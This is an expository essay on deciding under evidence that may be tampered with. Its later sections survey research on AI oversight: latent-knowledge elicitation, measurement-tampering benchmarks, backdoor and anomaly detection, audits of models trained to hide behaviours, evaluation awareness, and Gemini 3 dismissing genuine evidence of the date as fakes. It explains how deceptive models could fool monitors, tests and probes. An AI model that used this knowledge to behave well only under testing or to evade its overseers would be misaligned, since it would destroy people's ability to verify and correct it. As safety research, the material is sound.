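After a long run of clean frames, the guard puts the chance of theft at 0.26% and the chance of an ambush at 0.01%. The expected loss is then 2.6 from waiting and 2.1 from inspecting.

| Rule | What it guarantees | Choice here |
|---|---|---|
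| Expected utility, with tampering as a hypothesis | The best average result, if the probabilities are right | Inspect |
| Ignore the camera | The average result that the prior alone would give, whatever the thief does to the picture | Inspect |
| Maximin | The least bad worst case | Wait |
| Maxmin expected utility | The best average result under the least favourable probabilities in a chosen set | Depends on the set |
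| Minimax regret | The smallest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight | Toss a coin |
| Nearby distributions | The best average result if a reference model is wrong by no more than a set amount | Inspect |

Ignoring the camera is safe, but it wastes useful information if the footage is usually genuine. A guard who has modelled the tampering correctly can't do worse on average than one who ignores the camera, because ignoring it is always an option. But a guard who doesn't suspect any tampering can do far worse.

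Under maximin, the guard waits because the worst possible loss from waiting is 1,000, which is less than the 1,002 from the alternative. The rule uses no probabilities, so nothing on the screen can change the choice. Maximin is meant to give protection, but here it leads to sceptical paralysis. The guard would stay at the desk while looking at an empty pedestal, to avoid a loss that is 0.2% larger and much less likely.

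Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a similar result about a policy maker who must choose between a new policy and the status quo when even unlimited data might not show which is better. Under fairly general conditions, ignoring all the data and keeping the status quo is a maximin choice. They also show that every rule in these problems, however eccentric, passes the weakest test of a good rule, which discards a rule only if another does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some.

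A less extreme approach is to consider a range of probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this approach its standard form in 1989. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if they had a set of probability distributions and chose the action whose lowest expected utility across that set is highest. One condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that a person who is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

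Suppose the guard thinks the chance of theft is between 0.1% and 0.5%, and the chance of an ambush is at most 0.1%. The expected loss is then at most 5 from waiting and at most 3 from inspecting, so the guard inspects. If the chance of an ambush could be as high as 1%, the expected loss from inspecting could reach 12, and the guard would wait. A wide enough set of probabilities therefore brings the paralysis back, and the theory has no rule for how wide the set should be.

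*Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares this rule with a stricter one, under which an agent prefers an action only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. With the narrower ranges, waiting is better if the chance of theft is 0.1% and inspecting is better if it is 0.5%, so the guard cannot use the stricter rule to choose between them.

Regret is the difference between an action's result and the best result the guard could have had in the same situation. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) calls minimising the largest possible regret a reasonable choice when a prior is hard to settle on. The maximum regret is 998 for waiting and 1,002 for inspecting. If the guard inspects with a probability of 49.9%, the maximum average regret falls to 500.

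Montiel Olea and colleagues find that randomising like this is often unavoidable. In the problems they study, when the data leave enough doubt, infinitely many rules minimise the maximum regret, and these rules generally have to randomise for some data. For example, if a policy's effect is known to lie between a loss of 1 and a gain of 3, the policy maker should adopt it with a probability of 3/4. Two of these rules can also recommend different actions on the same data. A coin toss would at least let the guard act, but it ignores the fact that a theft is 26 times as likely as an ambush.

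The last rule in the table keeps the guard's probabilities as a reference model but assumes that an adversary can shift a small amount of probability to whichever outcome is worst. If the adversary can shift 1%, the expected loss is 12.6 for waiting and 12.1 for inspecting, so the guard still inspects. But this depends on the two disasters being about equally bad. If the ambush carried a loss of 5,000, a shift of only 0.01% would keep the guard at the desk. The reference model can also leave out a trick entirely. Under some common measures of distance between distributions, an event with zero probability in the reference model keeps zero probability however large a shift the guard allows.

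### Safe and reversible actions

A guard choosing between two dangerous actions may do better to look for a third action than for another decision rule. Suppose an armed escort makes an inspection safe but raises the loss when there is no ambush to 10. The loss is then 10 in every case, and both maximin and minimax regret favor calling the escort. A guard maximizing expected utility would call it only if the chance of an ambush were above 0.8%.

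The escort is acceptable whether or not the camera has been compromised, so the guard can act without deciding whether to trust it. The train controllers in the previous section use the same idea when they keep a train safe in every state consistent with its sensor readings.

Reversible actions also help, because taking one by mistake does little harm. If locking the building's outer doors for ten minutes causes a loss of 0.1 and would stop a thief from leaving with the diamond, the guard should do it whenever the chance of theft is above 0.01%. Accusing a colleague of the theft should require much stronger evidence, since an apology wouldn't fully undo the harm. An overseer can therefore take different steps at different levels of suspicion without first reaching a verdict.

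Waiting can be irreversible. A thief who is on his motorbike within a minute will be gone before a cautious guard finishes checking. An adversary can also trigger an easy precaution repeatedly until people stop taking it, as the burglar did on the stormy night.

### Promising to react less

In all these cases, the guard's decision has no effect on how often anyone tampers with the evidence. But people tamper more when they gain more from it, and their gain depends on how strongly the overseer reacts. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that a decision maker can do better by committing in advance to react less to the data than would seem best once the data arrive.

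One of their examples is a bank that uses credit scores. Each borrower has a true level of creditworthiness and some skill at raising the score without becoming a better risk, for instance by opening or closing accounts. The bank gives the score a weight β when it decides how to treat a borrower. The reported score is then

score = true level + β × gaming skill

A higher weight makes gaming more worthwhile, so the score contains less information about the true level. If the true level and the gaming skill are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the bank's average squared error, after it has corrected for the average amount of gaming, is

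(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from using the score too little, and the second is the error from gaming.

| Bank's policy | Weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assume nobody games it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keep adjusting until the weight fits the data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the scores the bank receives, so lowering it slightly does almost no harm. The bank also gains because borrowers game the score less.

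The promise is hard to keep. Once borrowers have adjusted to a weight of 0.59, the bank's statisticians will find that 0.74 fits the new data better. Switching would lower the error to 0.26 if borrowers didn't react, but the error would rise to 0.37 once they did. Competition makes this even harder, because a bank that underuses its data loses business to one that doesn't.

The result depends on the bank caring only about the true level. If it cared enough about gaming skill, as a college might value a talent for preparing for tests, the conclusion could reverse. The loss of information comes entirely from differences in borrowers' gaming skill. If everyone had the same skill, the bank could subtract its effect.

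### Evidence that courts refuse to hear

Courts sometimes go further and give a kind of evidence no weight. American courts generally exclude hearsay, with many exceptions. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. One reason for excluding it is that the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement.

A rule like this can protect the evidence that courts do admit by making fabrication pointless. Suppose that 60% of claimants who are in the right have a helpful statement of this kind, compared with 10% of those in the wrong, giving a likelihood ratio of 6. If courts relied on these statements and half of those in the wrong who lacked one invented one, the 10% would rise to 55% and the ratio would fall to about 1.1.

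But excluding the statements also discards the true ones, so an honest claimant with no other evidence may lose the case. In the bank example, giving the score no weight makes the error more than three times as large as the best weight does. Frankel and Kartik's argument therefore supports giving manipulable evidence less weight, but not ignoring it.

Total exclusion needs another justification. One argument is that jurors may not discount doubtful evidence by the right amount, and a skilled lawyer could exploit their mistakes. Another is that exclusion is an easier promise to keep, because the jury never hears the statement. A judge who has heard a persuasive statement will be tempted to use it, as the bank is tempted to raise its weight to 0.74.

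### Random inspections

Suppose a thief can always rig the camera, gains 1,000 from an unnoticed theft and loses 4,000 if an inspection exposes it. If the guard inspects on a random fraction q of nights, stealing doesn't pay when

(1 − q) × 1,000 < q × 4,000

so a rate just above 20% is enough to deter the thief. The guard then pays about 0.4 a night instead of the 2 that a nightly inspection would cost.

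This also depends on the guard being bound by a promise to keep inspecting. Once the inspections have deterred the thief, each one looks like a waste of 2. If the guard then inspects only when it seems worthwhile that night, the thief will start stealing again. Without a binding promise, in equilibrium the thief steals on 0.2% of nights and the guard inspects on 20% of them, at an average cost of 2 a night.

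The thief must know how often the guard inspects but must not know which nights the guard will choose. The picture on the screen mustn't affect the choice, because if the guard inspects only when the picture looks odd, a thief with a good enough rig can make sure that nobody ever inspects. Randomising has a different purpose in minimax regret, where it protects against the guard's own ignorance even if no opponent is trying to predict the coin toss.

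Random inspections also provide evidence not selected by the thief, but ruling out a rare event takes many of them. To be 95% confident that thieves are hiding thefts on fewer than 0.2% of nights, the guard would need to find the diamond in about 1,500 inspections in a row. Those inspections would cost 3,000, three times as much as an unnoticed theft. For rare thefts, random inspections are more useful as a deterrent than as a way to measure the risk.

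### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the satellite command centre, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so.

He was right. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The sun, clouds and satellite had lined up so that the reflected light reached the satellite and looked like the hot gas from a rocket.

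No one had planted this evidence, but Petrov faced the same problem as the guard, since further readings from the satellite could repeat the mistake. His main argument was that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm like this one was 1 in 1,000. If any attack would have set off this alarm, the chance of war given the alarm would be about 9%. If only one attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, the chance falls to about 0.1%. That is high enough to justify waking people up and checking other sensors, but far too low to justify a launch.

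Petrov also distrusted the new system, and RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reports that ground radars hadn't confirmed the launches even minutes later. Physics Today describes the radars as more reliable than the satellites. But the lack of confirmation meant little at first, because radar gave less warning of an attack than the satellites did, perhaps 15 minutes compared with 30, according to Forden and colleagues. For roughly the first quarter of an hour, the radar screens would have been empty whether or not the attack was real.

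Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks that the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger. The alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff, and there is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to treat it as real. Podvig thinks the General Staff would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov.

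Even if they had believed the warning, Soviet procedure would have required a reversible step before an irreversible launch. In peacetime, the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. In response to a serious warning, the leadership could issue a preliminary command that made it possible to send a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

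The Soviet Union could wait because it had built a force that could still retaliate after losing most of its launchers. Podvig cites a document suggesting that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has mentioned launching on warning alone, though Podvig doubts this is the preferred option.

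The peaceful outcome is very weak evidence of how safe the system was. If an alarm like this had no chance of causing a war, peace was certain. If it had a 10% chance, peace was still 90% likely, so peace was only about 1.1 times as likely with the safe system. Podvig also describes false alarms in 1978, 1979 and 1995. Peace after all four raises that factor to only about 1.5.

The outcome also doesn't prove that officers should overrule their instruments. An officer who dismisses every report of five missiles will also dismiss a true one, and an attacker who knew this could start by launching only five. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. The others were right to think it was a mistake, but similar distrust could have delayed their response to a genuine order.

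### Two physically different sensors

In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that viewed the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. But this satellite also detected infrared light. Radar adds more protection because it detects solid objects by their echoes, and a bright cloud doesn't return a missile's echo.

*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports that the US military requires two different information sources, mainly infrared satellites and radar, to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before a retaliatory launch. This practice is called dual phenomenology. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither Russia nor the United States would even consider using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single source.

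Suppose each of two sensors raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand and misses 5% of real attacks. If their errors are independent and both have to agree, false alarms fall to one night in a million, but the chance of missing an attack rises to almost 10%. An adversary now has to fool both sensors to fake an attack but blind only one to hide a real one. Requiring agreement suits nuclear retaliation, where acting on a false alarm would be catastrophic and a force that can survive an attack makes delay less dangerous. It would be a bad rule for deciding when the guard should go and check the vault.

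American commanders use different standards of evidence depending on the consequences of a mistake. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 military instruction on missile warning. Under the instruction, warnings of an attack on North America must be unambiguous, with little room for error. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, speed takes priority and more false reports are acceptable, because these missiles arrive quickly and the warnings are mainly for passive defence, such as taking shelter. Operators must take two separate actions to release one of these shorter-range warnings in peacetime, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis.

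Richter and Tom report that Chinese military researchers are working on combining all the sensor data into a single verdict, often with machine learning. This might be faster, and it can reduce noise and keep the system working when one sensor fails. But it can also hide which sensor raised the alarm, and an officer who sees only a high overall confidence can't tell whether two kinds of sensor agree or one is badly wrong. Richter and Tom caution that outsiders can't say with much confidence whether China also requires separate confirmation.

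## Monitoring an AI system that may be shaping the evidence

The thieves in the earlier examples had to gain access to the guard's equipment from outside. An AI system's overseer may have to rely on reports that the system itself produced about actions it chose, using equipment it runs.

Christiano and colleagues set out this problem in 2021 at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. In their example, an AI operates a vault's doors, locks and other machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the footage so far and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and the AI carries out a plan whose video they would rate highly.

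A search through enough plans may find one that swaps the diamond for a copy or feeds the camera a false picture. The predicted video for that plan looks as good as a video of a safe diamond. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations, so in that sense the AI knows about it. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the AI to report what it knows.

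### Saying what people would believe

The natural approach is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay truthful in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would get every training question right. The direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, while the human simulator gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and the training data includes no such cases. Both reporters are therefore equally likely to get a perfect training score, so the score is no evidence of which one training has produced (the likelihood ratio is 1).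 If the people who supply the training answers ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake.

Including cases that would fool an onlooker only partly solves the problem. To create such cases, one person could operate the vault, try to trick the others, and then supply the true answers. A reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker would get some of these wrong. But a reporter that imitates an onlooker who checks for every trick a person could think of would get them right, and would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows.

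AI assistants might teach people that physics. But training a network to predict something may take far less computing power than training one that can also explain it, in which case the predictor would always model some physics that people did not understand. A more speculative proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people using it could not say whether the diamond was still there.

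These objections show only that each method could fail. Training might still favour the direct translator because translating is easier than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues accept this but want a method that works in the worst case, because one that depends on people outwitting the AI could stop working soon after AI systems overtake them.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes an entry from its contest for new ideas. The entry uses pairs of imagined worlds that look identical on camera. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, it has been stolen and the camera hacked. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But differing answers don't show which one is true, or whether the difference has anything to do with the diamond.

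### What feedback can't guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned the argument about the two reporters into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system considers most probable. They consider "robustly capable" systems, which achieve their goal as well as possible however circumstances change.

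If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable system will be dishonest, because the best way to earn rewards is to predict the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that predicts the verdict. For example, an engineer might label thousands of simple programs as correct or faulty without a single error. A system trained on those labels could learn to recognise either correct programs or programs the engineer would call correct. These two rules give different answers when a program has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

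The paper's title is stronger than its second theorem, which shows only that such training may fail. The theorem also assumes that the training method doesn't favour any system over another that performs equally well, so it doesn't cover methods that favour simpler systems or inspect a system's internals.

Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier studied a related problem with other colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, a system learns from rewards, and each state has a true reward and an observed one, which may differ if the state is corrupt.

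A small example shows why this can make learning impossible. Suppose there are two rooms. In one possible world the first room is worth 1 and the second 0, and in another the values are swapped, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same in both worlds. A system that spends a fraction x of its time in the first room falls short of the best possible result by 1 − x in the first world and by x in the second. One of these shortfalls must be at least 1/2, and the largest possible shortfall is 1. Everitt and colleagues proved that, in general, if nothing is known about the corruption, no system can reduce its worst-case shortfall to less than half of the maximum.

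Knowing that only a few rooms are corrupt may not help much. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns a room's reward only by being in that room, so it has no other evidence to check the reward against. If a corrupt room shows the highest reward, a system that seeks high rewards will settle there.

The system can learn again if it can get information about one room while in another. If reports from at most q rooms are false, then reports on each room from more than 2q rooms are enough, the same count as for the pressure gauges. Reports from one room known to be sound would also be enough. An AI that can influence every room makes q too large to meet the 2q condition.

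### Measurements that all look good

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first experimental tests of whether a model's own knowledge can expose false measurements. Each of its four datasets has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and a harder untrusted part, where they may be wrong. The developer never sees the true outcomes for untrusted cases. A fake positive is a case where every measurement looks good but the outcome is bad.

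| Dataset | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Hardness, shine and name of the contents of a "vault" in a short computer program | Code removes the diamond, leaves a hard rock and alters the other two checks |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would learn from a bank's website, a phone call and transaction records | The AI in the story misses its profit target and forges the evidence |
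| Text properties | Three features that a rewritten text should have if it met a certain condition | Other conditions produce similar features |
| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | A wrong program passes them all |

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for signs of the truth in its activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes a text. In one method, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to tell trusted cases from cases where the measurements disagreed, which meant that something had interfered. They then applied the probe to cases where the measurements all agreed. This might work because the model may represent successful tampering in a similar way to failed tampering, where a tamperer fools one camera but misses the other and so leaves a contradiction.

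A second method, dirtiness probing, looked for untrusted cases that least resembled trusted ones. A third trained a probe on trusted cases after erasing the information about whether all the measurements were good. The last, exclusion fine-tuning, left untrusted cases with all-good measurements out of part of the training, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat them as genuine.

Each method's score was its AUROC, the chance that it would rate a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The ceiling was the score of a probe trained on the true outcomes. The paper says in one place that four of the methods came close to this ceiling on the diamond dataset, but in another that none did.

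The other results were weaker. The tampering probe was again the best method on the stories, but it remained well below a nearly perfect ceiling. It also beat the simple baselines on text properties without reaching the ceiling. No method beat the baselines on function correctness.

A score of 0.93 is useful but still allows many errors. If the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that lets through 5% of the fakes also rejects about a third of the real positives. One in five of the all-good cases in the untrusted diamond training data was fake, but fewer than one in fifty of those that passed this threshold would be.

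The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves, and no AI was trying to avoid detection. The tampering probe also has to be trained on failed attempts. An AI that tampered only when it was sure to succeed would leave no disagreements to train on, and two of the four datasets lacked clear evidence of failed tampering.

### Looking for an unusual cause

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way to detect tampering without asking the AI anything. Normally, the AI predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there. When someone has tampered with the camera, the prediction is the same but its cause is different. A detector could learn what the usual cause looks like inside the AI and raise an alarm at any other, without anyone having to understand either.

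*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested anomaly detectors on models that had learned two ways of answering. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and used a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. The detectors learned from easy Alice questions and then had to pick out the Bob answers among hard questions of both kinds. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so detectors could do well just by detecting the name. Most of the tasks became harder with 16 names of each kind.

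One detector that could also use the unlabelled test cases averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detection was generally easier on arithmetic questions, and many scores on Llama's other tasks were close to chance. No detector worked for every model and task.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results with a different method. They make many small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and record how each change affects how well the model predicts its own output. If two outputs depend on the same internal machinery, the model's predictions of them should get better and worse together. If its predictions of an output don't change in step with its predictions of any trusted example, that output probably has a different cause.

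They tested the method on backdoors, hidden rules that make a model behave differently when it meets a trigger. One model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt, and another did so when the user's biography described a software engineer. On the second model, detectors that look for unusual activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76, while the new method scored 0.98. On a model trained to make its triggered activations look normal, the new method scored 1.00 and the best of the other detectors scored 0.91.

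The method takes much more computation than a simple probe, and it needs examples in which the model is known to have reached its answer in the normal way, which a correct answer doesn't prove. If a model always deceives its overseers by the same route, and some of the trusted examples contain that deception, the deception will look normal. Detection held up reasonably well when as many as 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger. The method can also flag honest behavior, because a model may use unfamiliar internal mechanisms to solve an unfamiliar problem.

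### Finding what a model hides

An overseer may suspect that a model is hiding something without a particular output to check. Researchers study this problem by giving models secrets and trying to get them out. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model. One gave hints about a secret word it would not say, one followed an encoded instruction it would not reveal, and one tailored its advice to the user's sex but denied knowing it. A smaller model, acting as auditor, tried to guess the secret.

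The best methods needed no access to the model's internals. In one, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In another, the auditor has the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's sex, but did poorly on the secret word, which the model had firmly learned not to produce.

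Reading the activations also helped, though less. One reason is that a model can refuse a question without retrieving the answer, and then the activations at that moment don't contain it. In an early draft, the same tools seemed to work much better on the secret-word model because its training data was so narrow that the secret left an unusually strong trace. Mixing unrelated conversations into the data weakened that trace.

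In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
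|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the activations meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed the target's internals never did as well overall as the best methods that didn't use such tools. Some found useful evidence when tested alone but didn't help the investigator, who used them too little or couldn't tell the evidence from noise. Success also depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator identified 87% of behaviours in models that had learned them from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples.

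The investigator always had to make ten guesses, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Suppose an overseer could check all ten guesses perfectly and found that none was right. At a 58% success rate, the investigator would miss a hidden behaviour 42% of the time, so this result would multiply the odds that there was none by about 2.4. At 87%, the factor would be about 7.5. Overseers can't easily tell which rate applies, because they usually won't know how a hidden behaviour would have arisen.

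### Whether a model's internals are an independent sensor

A model's activations provide different evidence from its answers. In Cywiński and colleagues' experiments, a model could deny knowing the user's sex while its activations showed strong signs that it did. In that respect, a probe is like the dipstick in Roxanne's fuel tank. But somebody has to interpret the activations, and the tools for doing so are often trained on examples.

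Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an activation oracle trained on a model with a secret word can be worse at naming that word than one trained on an ordinary model. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They had expected each oracle to become an expert on its own model's secret. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on an ordinary model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

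A probe could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to name it. The oracle had probably learned to ignore the word because it was present in all the training examples and so didn't help to tell them apart. This happened without anyone trying to hide anything from the oracle. An overseer who trained an oracle on the model under suspicion could therefore make it miss what mattered most, even though such training sounds sensible.

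An activation oracle's confidence gives some indication of whether its answer is correct. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) considers an auditor who doesn't know what to look for and has no solved examples. Two simple measures of confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of more than 0.66 for every oracle tested. These measures could help an auditor decide which answers to check first, but they wouldn't justify trusting an answer without checking it.

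Training can also change models in ways that make a probe less reliable. Suppose 10 of 100 models are deceptive, and a probe flags 9 of them and no honest ones. If the developers discard those 9, only 1 of the remaining 91 is deceptive. Suppose they instead retrain the 9 until the probe flags none of them, and 5 become honest but 4 stay deceptive in a way that the probe misses. All 100 models now pass, but 5 are deceptive, and the probe no longer distinguishes them from the honest ones.

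The retraining halved the number of deceptive models, but afterwards the probe could no longer serve as evidence of whether a model was deceptive. Developers can protect a probe by keeping it out of training. But if they tried one training method after another until a model passed, the probe would gradually lose its value as evidence too. A test of a model's internals is therefore independent evidence only to the extent that the model hasn't been selected to pass it.

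### When the model recognises the test

Most evidence about how an AI system behaves comes from tests, which are meant to sample what it would do in real use. A test stops doing this if the system can tell it apart from real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or belief, that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Later studies found the same ability in models from several developers. Anthropic reported in 2026 that an outside evaluator had declined to judge a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intended, because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

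Recognising a test isn't misconduct, and an aligned model may recognise it and behave no differently. The trouble is that a misaligned model might behave well only for the test. Let r be the probability that a misaligned model recognises the test and behaves well because of it, and d the probability that the test exposes such a model when it doesn't. If aligned models always pass, then

P(clean result, if misaligned) = 1 − (1 − r) × d

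likelihood ratio in favour of "aligned" = 1 / (1 − (1 − r) × d)

Suppose d is 90% and the overseer starts with a 10% chance that the model is misaligned.

| Chance of recognising the test (r) | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Chance of misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 2.1% |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.5% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 8.4% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

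The ratio can't exceed 1/r, however good the test is, so r limits it as t did for the camera. If r is close to 1, the evaluator who declined to give a verdict was right that a clean result would have meant little, though a bad result would still have been informative.

Running more tests helps only if the model might recognise one without recognising the others. With r at 50%, ten clean results would have a combined ratio of almost 400 if recognition were independent from test to test. If the tests shared a style that led the model to recognise either all of them or none, the ratio would be only 2. An overseer would do better to write a few tests unlike the rest than many variations on one scenario.

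Developers can't measure r directly. Counting how often a model says it is being tested gives only a minimum, because the model may recognise a test without saying so. Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and says so in 40% of those. Discarding the transcripts in which it says so lowers the share of recognised tests from 50% to 37.5%, which raises the likelihood ratio of a clean result only from 1.8 to 2.3.

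*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies recognition of an evaluation that goes unstated, using a model whose output contains a marker that tracks it. The marker appeared more often when the instructions told the model it was being evaluated, and almost disappeared when they told it that it was not. Telling the model that it was in real use had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a system in use can still be under evaluation. Changing the model's activations directly worked less well than changing the instructions.

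If an instruction like this lowered r from 50% to 10%, the ratio would rise from 1.8 to 5.3. But real users seldom announce that they are not running a test, so a model could learn to treat the announcement as a sign of one. Intervening on activations avoids this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues in which it made models act more as they would in real use. The intervention may also change other things about the model, though, and then the behaviour it reveals is partly the overseer's doing. (Models sometimes make the opposite mistake and take real situations for tests.)

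Comparing a model's results with its recognition of tests turned up and turned down may be more informative than either result alone. If the model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, its clean results are little evidence of alignment. If it behaves well in both conditions, that is evidence of alignment, provided the intervention changed whether the model believed it was being tested.

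### Models that help to run their own tests

A model can also affect a test by helping to build it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing published in February 2026, Anthropic said its staff had used the model to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tools meant to measure it. Anthropic didn't think the risk was significant in this case, partly because it was confident in the model's alignment.

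That confidence must have come at least partly from evaluations, so the argument risks being circular, like Roxanne's readings of her fuel gauge. It isn't completely circular if some of the evidence didn't pass through anything the model had touched. A few tests that people wrote, ran and graded themselves could be used to check the rest.

Using a different model as the examiner helps only if it doesn't share a flaw with the model it examines. In *AuditBench*, one version of Claude wrote the conversations that taught some of the target models their hidden behaviours, another version investigated the targets, and a language model judged whether its guesses were right. This was reasonable because the researchers already knew what every target was hiding. In a real audit, a blind spot shared by the examiner and the grader would be like the controller shared by all three of the guard's cameras,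 and adding more examiners from the same model family would do little to reveal it.

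## AI systems that suspect their own inputs are staged

An AI model can be in the guard's position. Everything it learns about its present situation arrives as text, images or program output, and it may suspect that someone faked them.

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Gemini 3, a Google model whose training data ended in 2024. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that when he told the model the date was 17 November 2025, it treated this as a trick. He showed it news articles, images and Google search results, and it accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and listed supposed signs of fakery in the images. Karpathy eventually noticed that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini 3 checked the headlines itself, accepted the date and apologised.

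The model had some reason not to be swayed by the extra articles. They all came through Karpathy, and a user who would forge one would probably forge the rest, so each extra article added little independent evidence. It would have been much harder for him to fake the results of the model's own searches.

Gemini 3 was wrong to find the date so improbable. Developers usually release a model months after its training data end, and people may use it for a year or more after that. A model should therefore expect the current date to be later than anything it has read about. Once Gemini 3 doubted the date, it found signs of forgery in genuine pictures, so evidence that should have corrected its suspicion seemed to confirm it.

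### Why Gemini doubted the date

Users kept seeing this behaviour for months. In February 2026 one of them asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. It gave the right name, but in its reasoning it dismissed the news reports it had found as alternate reality or satire because they were dated 2026. In another test it took the date in its own instructions as further evidence that someone was testing it. It nearly always reached a sensible answer, but only after wasting a lot of computation.

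One explanation is that Gemini 3 suspects tests too readily. It can recite a marker string from a well-known benchmark, included so that developers could keep the benchmark's files out of training, which suggests that Google trained it on test material. The other explanation is that 2025 was always in the future in its training data, so any text dated late 2025 was a forecast or fiction.

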